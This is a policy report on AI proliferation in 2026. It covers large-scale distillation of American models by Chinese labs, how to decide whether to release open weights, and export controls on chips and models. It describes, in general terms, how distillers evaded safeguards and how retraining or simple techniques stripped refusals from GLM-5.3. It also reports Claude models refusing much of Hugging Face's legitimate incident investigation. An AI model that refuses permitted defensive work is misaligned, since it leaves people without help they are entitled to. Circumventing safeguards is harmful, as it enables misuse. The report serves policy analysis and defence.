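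Anthropic found in its own experiments that distilling a frontier model can help a student model gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. It gives no figures, but the finding is plausible because better general reasoning helps with almost every task. Filtering out dangerous topics is therefore not enough to stop these abilities from spreading through distillation.

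### The September 2026 advisory and the replies

The most detailed official accusation is the joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. They called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They also called DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data DeepSeek obtained through distillation.

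The advisory gives no totals for individual companies. Anthropic published its own counts for Claude the same month, and they are far higher than "millions" suggests.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
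| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

Together these total about 190 million exchanges, compared with the 16 million that Anthropic disclosed in February. Not all of them became training data. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented its replies as their own models' work. Moonshot saved at least some of those exchanges for training. Z.ai used most of its traffic to clean up data it had already collected.

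Some details of the advisory are weak. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3. But those two models came out months after DeepSeek first released R1 in early 2025, so they could only have contributed to later versions. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI publishes for anyone to use. Anthropic's account also does not clearly support the claim that Moonshot used Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic says Moonshot's campaign targeted the Opus models, and the only attempt on Fable that it describes in detail was by Z.ai. Anthropic's records still support the general charge, but the claim about K3 rests on evidence that the government has not published.

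OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a large scale, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

The six companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment on the advisory, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models*. DeepSeek had earlier said that it trained V3 on material from the web and had not intentionally used text generated by OpenAI's models, Shepparton News reported. It could still have used such text unintentionally, since the web contains a lot of it.

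China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson described distillation as common practice, said that American companies had distilled Chinese models too, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. The ministry had earlier made a similar statement about Kimi K3. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, observed in a note on its translation of that statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, that the ministry had denied the copying while arguing that everyone does it. Distillation is common, but the companies mostly object to the fake accounts, the breach of their terms and the scale.

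### How much of the followers' progress it explains

If distillation accounts for most of Chinese companies' progress, stopping it would delay them a great deal. IFP gives the clearest estimate. It puts the American lead at about eight months and reports an American industry estimate that countering distillation could add another seven, which would nearly double the lead.

The formula for independent development gives a rough check on the seven-month estimate. If distillation divides the cost of a model by k, and costs fall by a factor of r each year, it saves a company with a fixed budget ln(k)/ln(r) years. A saving of seven months means that distillation cuts the cost by a factor of about 1.9 if costs fall threefold a year, or about 3.8 if they fall tenfold. Both are in line with the several-fold savings that Epoch AI considers plausible. This shows only that the estimate is reasonable,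 and the American companies behind it have a commercial interest in a high figure.

The companies' behaviour also suggests that they value the data highly. Anthropic observed that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. But a company may work hard to get data that gives it only a modest advantage if the data costs little.

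Sceptics doubt that distillation explains as much as Washington claims. After the White House accused Moonshot in July, several researchers called the charge "political" or "reckless", as Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*. Some pointed to the lack of published evidence, and others to K3's technical innovations. They also argued that a model's output has no copyright, so copying it is not theft. That legal argument has no bearing on how much the copying helped.

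A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, pointed out that Fable 5 had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, and joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. Fable 5 had also been available for three days in June. More importantly, a company can add distilled data in the last stages of training, which take much less time than training a whole model.

Developers train language models on trillions of tokens, so the billions of tokens in the advisory could replace only a tiny part of that text. They could matter far more in post-training, where a modest amount of good reasoning or programming data can change what a model does. Chinese companies would still need a strong base model of their own, and Moonshot's K3 seems to be an example. According to IFP, the White House has asserted that Moonshot trained K3 on advanced NVIDIA chips accessed through cloud services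 in Thailand.

A direct test would be to train the same model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. The companies have not published such a comparison, and outsiders do not have the data to run one. A planner should treat seven months as an optimistic estimate of what a complete block on distillation would gain against Chinese companies, and expect less from the partial block that is achievable.

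### Defences against copying and what they cost

Denying access altogether has worked best so far. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distill Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, neither of which is sold to the public. A developer that sells a model to everyone has to combine several weaker measures.

Identity checks make it harder to open large numbers of accounts under false names. Anthropic requires them when it sees signs of abuse, such as use from an unsupported country, and bans accounts that fail. It has also tightened verification in its programmes for students, security researchers and start-ups, because fraudsters often used those programmes. As a result, legitimate users in these groups now face more checks than large companies with contracts.

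Copying a model's capabilities takes many requests, which usage limits can restrict and monitoring can detect. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. Classifiers look for large, repetitive sets of requests focused on a few valuable skills. Anthropic also tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them, since banning accounts one at a time achieves little. But a legitimate business running automated agents may also send thousands of similar requests, so strict limits would slow its work and a mistaken ban could stop it.

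Hiding a model's reasoning makes the outputs people collect less useful for copying the model. Claude, for example, now shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. This also withholds the full text from everyone else, including programmers trying to find out why the model made a mistake and researchers who study how it reasons.

The NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend subtly altering replies to suspected copiers so that the replies are less useful for training. This could hurt a copier more than a ban would, because the copier may not notice and may train on the damaged data. It is also the hardest defence to justify to honest customers, because anyone wrongly suspected would get worse answers, perhaps about a medicine or a bridge, and would not know to appeal. Developers would need to be far more certain that a customer is copying before altering replies than before asking for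 identification.

When a company protects one model, copiers can switch to less protected ones, including those of other companies. Anthropic reports that Z.ai tried to extract hacking skills from Fable, Anthropic's best model, before releasing GLM-5.3, but gave up because the safeguards degraded the results. Z.ai then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and a rival American company's best model because its staff judged both to be less protected.

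Sharing threat data would help with this, because a campaign that looks small to each company may look large when they combine their records. But competitors that exchange information about customers risk breaking antitrust law, and the customers lose some privacy. IFP recommends official guidance that such sharing is lawful, followed by a law to protect it. A bill before Congress would give companies a defence in court, but IFP expects they could use it only after an expensive exchange of evidence, and wants judges to dismiss such cases promptly. IFP also proposes that CAISI work with industry on guidelines to raise the minimum level of protection, so that the least careful developer no longer determines how much a copier can get.

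## Deciding whether to publish a model's weights

Filters, identity checks and usage limits work only while the weights stay on the developer's machines. Once the developer publishes them, it can no longer inspect users' requests or cancel their accounts.

### Why nobody can undo a release

A developer can delete the weights from its own site, but people who have already downloaded them can keep using and sharing them. The developer also can't see what these people do with the model, because it runs on their own computers. After an attack, the developer has no usage records to search, unlike a company that rents out its model.

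Safeguards are also easy to lose. A model refuses dangerous requests because its developer trained it to, and someone who has the weights can train it further until it stops refusing. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) put the cost of stripping the safeguards from GLM-5.3 at a few thousand dollars of computing. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) adds that people who retrain a model for harmless purposes can weaken its safeguards by accident, and that standard tests often miss the change. Licences offer little protection. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but its models allegedly ended up in Chinese military work.

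Weights given only to approved people can easily leak. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for access. Within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum, and copies were circulating freely. Every recipient has a complete copy, so one careless or dishonest person can leak the whole model. If 500 people have the weights and each has a 1 in 200 chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is about 92%.

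Özcan and colleagues still see a role for letting only vetted researchers download a model's weights, as some biomedical databases do with patient data. They also suggest sandboxes, in which researchers experiment with a model without receiving its weights. The LLaMA leak is a strong reason to prefer sandboxes for models that would be dangerous in public hands.

### Why withholding depends on other developers

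Withholding a model's weights takes effect immediately, but it keeps a capability off the internet only until another developer at the same level publishes its weights. If six developers have reached that level, and each independently has an 80% chance of withholding its weights, the chance that all six do is about 26%.

This had already happened on a small scale in 2025. Anthropic had warned that Claude Opus 4 might help someone make biological or chemical weapons, and did not release the weights. DeepSeek's updated R1, which anyone could download, scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that those benchmarks do not measure the dangers Anthropic was testing for, so R1 may have been less dangerous than its scores suggest.

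The comparison was much closer in 2026. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April because of its hacking ability, and by the end of August Z.ai had published GLM-5.3, which was nearly as good at building working attacks. Anthropic's restriction gave defenders a few months, and it could not have given them more without Z.ai's cooperation.

### A procedure for the decision

A developer should begin by testing the model with its safeguards removed, since some users will remove them. This means retraining a copy to be as dangerous as possible and giving it the tools an attacker would have. Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI did this with gpt-oss in a 2025 study, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They trained the model to do as well as it could on biological and hacking tasks. It still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model, and added little to what other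 open models could do. OpenAI then published the weights.

The next step is to compare the retrained model with the best ones that people can already download. A government body can help with this comparison. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights. CAISI reported that K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get in turning a software flaw into a working attack. That score put K3 ahead of GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model at hacking.

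If this comparison allows every new model to be slightly more dangerous than the last, a series of small steps can lead to any level of danger. A developer therefore also needs a fixed limit, such as substantial help with making a pandemic virus, above which it will not publish a model's weights, whatever others have done.

To estimate the added risk, suppose that h₀ is the expected harm per month with the models already available, h₁ is the expected harm per month after the release, and T is the number of months until someone else would publish an equivalent. Then

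added harm = (h₁ − h₀) × T

Delaying the release by d months reduces T to T − d. If a rival would publish in four months, a two-week delay removes about an eighth of the added harm, and more if defenders use the time to reduce h₁. The developer can weigh the result against the benefits of having the model available for those extra months.

These numbers are all hard to estimate, and developers can misuse T to justify publishing. Each can argue that its release hardly matters because a rival will publish soon, and if they all reason this way, they will all publish. Developers should therefore base their estimates of T on what rivals have announced or done before, and any developer that would withhold its weights if its rivals did the same should say so publicly.

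The last step is to choose among four options.

| Choice | When it fits | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | The retrained model adds little to what people can already download | Nothing |
| Delayed release | Defenders can repair the likely targets within a known time | The weights, until the release date |
| Reduced version | A smaller or differently trained model keeps most of the benefits without the dangerous ability | The full model |
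| No release | The possible harm is severe and defenders have no good answer to it | The full model, unless someone steals it |

If the evidence is unclear, the developer should wait, because it can still publish later but can never withdraw what it has published.

### A worked example: GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026 Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how the company evaluated the model with vetted security partners and then published the weights under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use.

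In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the controls added to GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time. A risk estimate should therefore assume that attackers can use the model's full abilities. GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, as Blanco (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3*. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but other testers also found the model unusually capable. CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. The security firm Irregular found that it could complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

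The best downloadable alternative was probably Kimi K3, which Moonshot had released in July, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). K3 was well behind the frontier in hacking, so GLM-5.3 was much better at it. No other developer had announced an open model of similar ability, though Chinese companies had been publishing strong models every month or so.

If T was about four months, the two-week delay removed only an eighth of the added harm. That might have been enough time for the partners to fix particular flaws, but many hospitals and small companies take months to install a fix. A delay of three or four months would have suited the evidence better, with vetted security teams using the model through Z.ai's service in the meantime. Z.ai would have lost some publicity and perhaps customers, and a rival could have published first.

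The harm so far is hard to judge. Blanco reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert found no serious attacks publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release, and thought this weakened the case for banning open models. The absence of attributed attacks counts against the most alarming predictions. But investigators often can't tell which model an attacker ran on private hardware, and a month is a short time to plan, carry out and discover a major attack.

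Attackers do use models of this kind. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the attackers who breached several large South Korean banks in late September and early October used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. Because the case involved a different model, it provides little evidence of how much GLM-5.3 added.

### Making published models resist retraining

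If developers could build safeguards that survive retraining, they could publish stronger models safely. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues described three approaches that they considered promising but at an early stage. Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) trains a model to make later attempts to remove its safeguards less effective. Deep-Lock encrypts the weights so that only someone with a key can modify the model. Machine unlearning tries to erase dangerous knowledge while keeping the rest, but it was unclear at the time whether it would work on large models or survive determined retraining.

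Never teaching the model the dangerous material worked better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological weapons out of the training data for language models with 6.9 billion weights. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times what earlier defences had withstood. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

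Those models were tiny by the standards of 2026. Filtering also suits biology better than hacking, because dangerous biology depends on specialised knowledge that a developer can leave out of the training data, while hacking draws on the same programming skill that makes a model useful. Removing enough data to prevent hacking would probably also make the model bad at programming.

Safeguards that resist removal make misuse more expensive but do not rule it out. Raising the cost of removal from a few thousand dollars to $1 million would deter most criminals but not a state. The protection also fails if a single well-funded group retrains the model and publishes the result. The safeguards on GLM-5.3 show that such resistance was not yet standard in 2026, so developers should still base the decision to publish on what a model can do without safeguards.

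### The case for openness

Open weights let researchers examine and retrain a model in ways that no company's service allows. They also lower prices and let companies adapt a model to their own work and keep their data in-house. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from the technology industry, compares open models with open-source software, which underlies most of the internet and much of the US government's computing.

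Few people dispute these benefits for models without dangerous capabilities. Anthropic, which sells only access to its own models, calls such open models a public good. Critics had accused it of wanting a ban on open weights to protect its business, but it denies ever having sought one. People mostly disagree about which models are too dangerous to publish, and whether it helps for one company to withhold its weights when others publish theirs.

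Open weights give users independence that is harder to obtain any other way. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that only open weights can make an AI truly the user's property, but that they also make it impossible to keep the AI from criminals. Without open weights, users risk losing access, as everyone did within hours when Fable 5 was suspended in June. Nobody can take back a downloaded model, which protects ordinary users but also terrorists.

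That independence covers only the version the user already has, and anyone who wants a better one still depends on the developer. The House committee also notes that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

Of the benefits of publishing weights, security most directly challenges the case for withholding them. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face asked Claude Opus and Fable to help investigate. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* recounts that they refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analysing an attack like launching one. Hugging Face then turned to a version of GLM-5.2, which provided useful information.

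Vetted access could have met the same need, but only if Hugging Face had obtained it before the attack. Until vetted access programmes reach many more defenders, withholding models will leave some of them without help when they need it most. GLM-5.2 was also weaker than GLM-5.3, so the case supports publishing useful security models but doesn't show that the strongest ones should be public.

The comparison with open-source software is a weaker argument for publishing weights. Programmers can read source code, find a flaw and send everyone a correction. They can't find a dangerous ability by reading a model's billions of weights, and releasing a corrected model doesn't remove the copies of the old one that attackers have kept.

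### Who publishes in 2026

Chinese companies are the leading publishers of strong open-weight models. Their models' share of AI workloads worldwide rose from 1% in late 2024 to 30% at the end of 2025, according to War on the Rocks' *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks* (2026). Alibaba's Qwen family alone had more than 700 million downloads. In *Two Loops* (2026), Luong counted over 100,000 derivatives of Qwen on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

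American companies use these models too. On 20 November 2026, two House committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published an investigation that focused on Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the programming tool Cursor. Smalley (2026) reports that the companies used Chinese models for customer assistance, programming and taking inventory (*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

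The chairmen compared the trend to the spread of cheap Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment. They expect AI models to be harder to trace, because users can adapt and rename them and build them into other products. They also argued that GLM-5.3 had disproved the assumption that Chinese models are safely six months behind in hacking. The measurements don't fully support that claim, since the lag was still six to seven months in October, though it was shorter on some tests.

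Their main worry is American dependence on China, and their first recommendation is to build an American alternative. An American open model might be safer for DoorDash to use, but a criminal could download it as easily as a Chinese one. If it were stronger than the Chinese models, it would increase proliferation.

### Whether China will keep publishing

According to The Wire China, Reuters reported in July that China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, including a possible ban on publishing them. On 16 October the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers models that contain restricted technology and are deployed abroad. It exempts use through apps and programming interfaces and technology that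 is already public, and it promises simpler licensing for open-source exports.

*A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, an October analysis by Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, treats the draft as a sign that Beijing may be turning away from its long support for open models. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, had already predicted that China's most powerful models would not stay freely downloadable. Catherine Thorbecke is less convinced, arguing in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing is making clear that it can close off its models but is not doing so now.

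China also has strong reasons to keep publishing. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, explain that open models help make up for its shortage of computing power and give its chipmakers a target to optimise their products for. They expect a tiered system, with basic models freely available, frontier models subject to a security review, and the most sensitive ones restricted to use inside China. The October draft is closer to that system than to a general closure. But Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, wrote in August that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance openness against control, and the draft still allows it to move towards either.

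A tiered system could delay terrorists and criminals everywhere by more than any American company could by withholding its own models, but it would not keep the same capabilities from the Chinese government. It would also require reliable tests, because a dangerous model that passed the review by mistake would spread worldwide. Governments outside China have little influence over this, because their export controls are limited. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) finds that such controls can reduce these risks only at certain points in the supply chain.

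## Controlling exports of chips, chipmaking equipment and models

Governments have controlled AI hardware for longer, and more successfully, than AI models. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, and a state that cannot buy them has to smuggle them, rent them or make its own. Since October 2022 the United States has tried to stop China from doing any of these. In June 2026 it applied the same export control law directly to two AI models, but withdrew the order within three weeks.

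### Why hardware is easier to control

Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips or the parts and machines they depend on. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that train frontier models, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of them. Each chip needs high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory in large quantities. Chipmakers need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to print the finest circuits, and only ASML in the Netherlands sells them. Each machine costs well over $100 million and fills dozens of shipping containers.

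Most advanced chipmaking happens outside the United States. The foreign direct product rule extends American export controls to foreign-made goods if their makers used certain American technology, as almost every advanced chip factory does. The United States also needed help from the Netherlands and Japan, which introduced their own controls on chipmaking equipment in 2023.

Chips are also bulky and easy to count. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips weighs about 130 kilograms. A smuggler can move a few servers in a van, but supplying a frontier developer requires regular shipments involving freight companies, shell buyers and false paperwork, any of which can expose the operation.

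Controls on chips alone would only hold until the target country built its own factories. Controls on chipmaking equipment are meant to delay that.

### How a chip control works

A control begins with a performance threshold. The main American measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. Since October 2023 the main threshold for requiring an export licence has been a TPP of 4,800, with lower limits for chips that have high performance for their area. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of 2,368, to sell in China without a licence. TPP doesn't measure memory speed, and the H20's memory is faster than the H100's. The H20 is therefore slow at training but good at running finished models,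 which depends heavily on memory speed.

An exporter whose chip is above the threshold applies for a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. BIS consults other departments and follows a set policy for each destination, under which it may favour approval, presume refusal or decide case by case.

The exporter also has to find out who will use the chips and for what. Warning signs include a buyer with no history in computing or an address that could not house a data centre. This is the weakest step, because a buyer can pass every check and then resell the chips. Many of the rules apply only if the exporter has "knowledge" of a forbidden use, so an exporter deceived by a customer may not have broken any rule.

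Enforcement is the last step, and it usually comes much later. BIS can fine a company or cut it off from American goods, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges, but by then the chips are often already running in China.

### The American rules from 2022 to 2026

Each new American rule has mostly dealt with a way around the one before it.

| Date | Main change | What Chinese companies could still do |
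|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for chips with both high performance and fast connections, and for equipment for advanced factories | Buy the A800 and H800, which Nvidia made with slower connections |
| October 2023 | No more test of connection speed, and more countries covered | Buy the H20, or rent stronger chips abroad |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory and more equipment | Use memory they had stockpiled |
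| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Framework: worldwide chip licensing and the first controls on model weights | Carry on as before, because BIS never enforced it |
| April 2025 | Licences for the H20 | Wait: Washington reversed course in July |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for chips such as Nvidia's H200, in place of presumed refusal | Buy whatever BIS approved |
| November 2026 | Licences for chips going to data centres that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies | Rent smaller amounts |

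The AI Diffusion Framework was the most ambitious of these rules. According to Orrick's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items and AI Model Weights* (2025), it required licences to ship advanced chips almost anywhere except 18 allied countries, and gave most other countries a quota of computing power. It also included what ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* calls the first export controls on AI models.

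Those controls covered the weights of models trained with 10^26 operations or more, but exempted open-weight models. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explains that companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could still export the covered weights, except to countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also applied to some weights that foreign companies had produced on chips made with American technology.

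The framework took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies generally had until 15 May to comply, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. Days before that deadline, the new Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. The framework formally remained in effect until November 2026 but never limited anyone's capabilities.

### The rule in force since 19 November 2026

The current rule deals mainly with rented computing. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export. A Chinese company that could not import a chip could therefore legally use the same chip remotely if it was in Malaysia. BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence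 Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments.

The rule does this by controlling the chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone shipping advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to certain customers. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. A Chinese company's Singaporean subsidiary is therefore covered. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after its chips have arrived.

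Twelve million TPP equals about 758 H100s. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, that many chips would need more than ten years for a training run of 10^26 operations, so no Chinese company could train a frontier model in one such data centre without someone needing a licence. BIS adds together the computing power of data centres linked to work as one, but a company could rent 700 chips in each of 20 unconnected centres. Those chips would be poorly suited to one large training run, which needs fast links between chips, but quite useful for experiments, producing synthetic data and serving customers.

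The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk of diversion to China. Customers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. Moonshot allegedly rented the chips for Kimi K3 in Thailand. The rule also removed the Diffusion Framework's category for model weights.

It took effect on 19 November 2026, but data centres already serving Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. In early December it was therefore in force, but those data centres could continue their existing services without a licence.

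### When controls begin to limit capability

After the deadlines pass, buyers keep the chips they have already bought. High-Flyer, the investment fund behind DeepSeek, had acquired about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the first controls. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2023 that Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips in case the rules tightened. In December 2024, 14 months after Washington stopped sales of Nvidia's H800 chip, DeepSeek released its V3 model, which it had trained on 2,048 H800s.

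Stockpiled chips lose their value for frontier training fairly quickly. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, a stock of chips large enough for a frontier training run today would supply a quarter or a fifth of one next year, and a sixteenth or less the year after. Old chips stay useful much longer for reproducing a fixed capability.

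China has far less computing power than the United States. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that about 75% of the performance in its dataset was in the United States and 15% in China, though the dataset covered only 10% to 20% of the world's total. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) likewise puts the two countries' combined share at about 90%.

The formula for independent development gives a rough estimate of the delay this gap causes. Having a fifth of the computing power causes a delay of about eight months if costs fall tenfold a year, and about 18 months if they fall threefold. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, so the gap in computing power could account for the whole lag. The controls did not necessarily cause that gap, since American companies also spend far more on chips.

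### How much gets through

Smuggling is hard to measure because only failed attempts become public. In the June 2025 CNAS report *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a best guess of 140,000. The *Financial Times* found that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached China in the three months after the United States restricted exports of the H20.

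The cases in court are smaller. In December 2025 the US Justice Department described a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, or roughly 5,000 chips at about $30,000 each. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers worth about $390 million, which had gone on to Malaysia. In another case, EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats want records on whether officials mishandled an investigation into a Singapore company.

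The estimates of chip smuggling differ widely from the amounts documented in prosecutions, so they could be far off. If the estimate of 140,000 chips is about right, smuggling could supply one or two very large clusters a year. That would matter a great deal to a single Chinese developer, but it is a small number compared with the millions of chips Nvidia sells elsewhere each year.

The largest known leak came through a manufacturer. TSMC made processor parts for a customer that was secretly acting for Huawei, a Chinese technology company under American sanctions. Gregory Allen of CSIS, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that Huawei had obtained more than two million of these parts, enough for up to a million of its Ascend 910C chips. That June, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. One failed customer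 check may therefore have given Huawei enough parts for up to five years of production at that rate.

Chinese chipmakers still lack extreme ultraviolet machines, although they bought older equipment in preparation for tighter rules. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023. In December 2025 Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that the AI chips Huawei made that year had about 5% of the combined computing power of Nvidia's, and that the share would fall to 2% by 2027 because Nvidia was improving faster. If he is right, the equipment controls have been working, but the estimate comes from a supporter of the controls, and a breakthrough in Chinese chipmaking would change the forecast.

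### Checking where chips are

A chip that can prove its location would make resale much riskier. In the method that Asher Brass and Onni Aarne described in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), a trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server measures the time t this takes. Since no signal travels faster than light, the chip can be no further away than

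d = c × t / 2

where c is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 750 kilometres away. The Chinese island of Hainan is roughly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there. Slow networks can make an honest chip look further away than it is, but a smuggler has no way to make a distant chip look near, short of extracting its key and putting it in another device.

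The basic version of the location check needs only software on recent chips. Nvidia's newer data-centre chips already contain suitable keys, so what remains is to write an update and set up servers near the places where chips are supposed to be. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built location software that customers could choose to install, beginning with its Blackwell chips. Smugglers would not install it, so regulators would have to make the check compulsory and treat any chip that does not respond as missing.

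Stronger versions need new chips. A chip could slow down or stop unless it regularly received a fresh digital licence, or it could destroy its key if someone opened the package. Designing these features into the hardware takes years, and the millions of chips already in use would never have them.

The checks also show only where a chip is. Chips in Malaysia rented by a Chinese company would pass, so location checks must be combined with rules on remote access. The checks can put off buyers too. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected "backdoors" in the H20, and Nvidia denied having built any.

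### The June 2026 order on Mythos and Fable

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before providing Claude Fable 5 or the restricted Claude Mythos 5 to any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The order gave no details of the security concern behind it, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known American export control on a particular frontier model.

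The department used an "is-informed" letter, which notifies one company that it needs a licence and takes effect without a public rulemaking. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

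Both grounds were open to challenge. BIS had advised for years that remote use of software on an American server was not an export, yet the letter treated remote use of a model as one. A bill then before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would have given BIS power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought BIS lacked that power. The military intelligence rule names particular countries, but the department used it to require licences for every foreign person. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's authority.

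The November rule on data centres avoids some of these problems because it controls chip shipments, which BIS clearly has the power to regulate. It affects remote access only indirectly, through those shipments.

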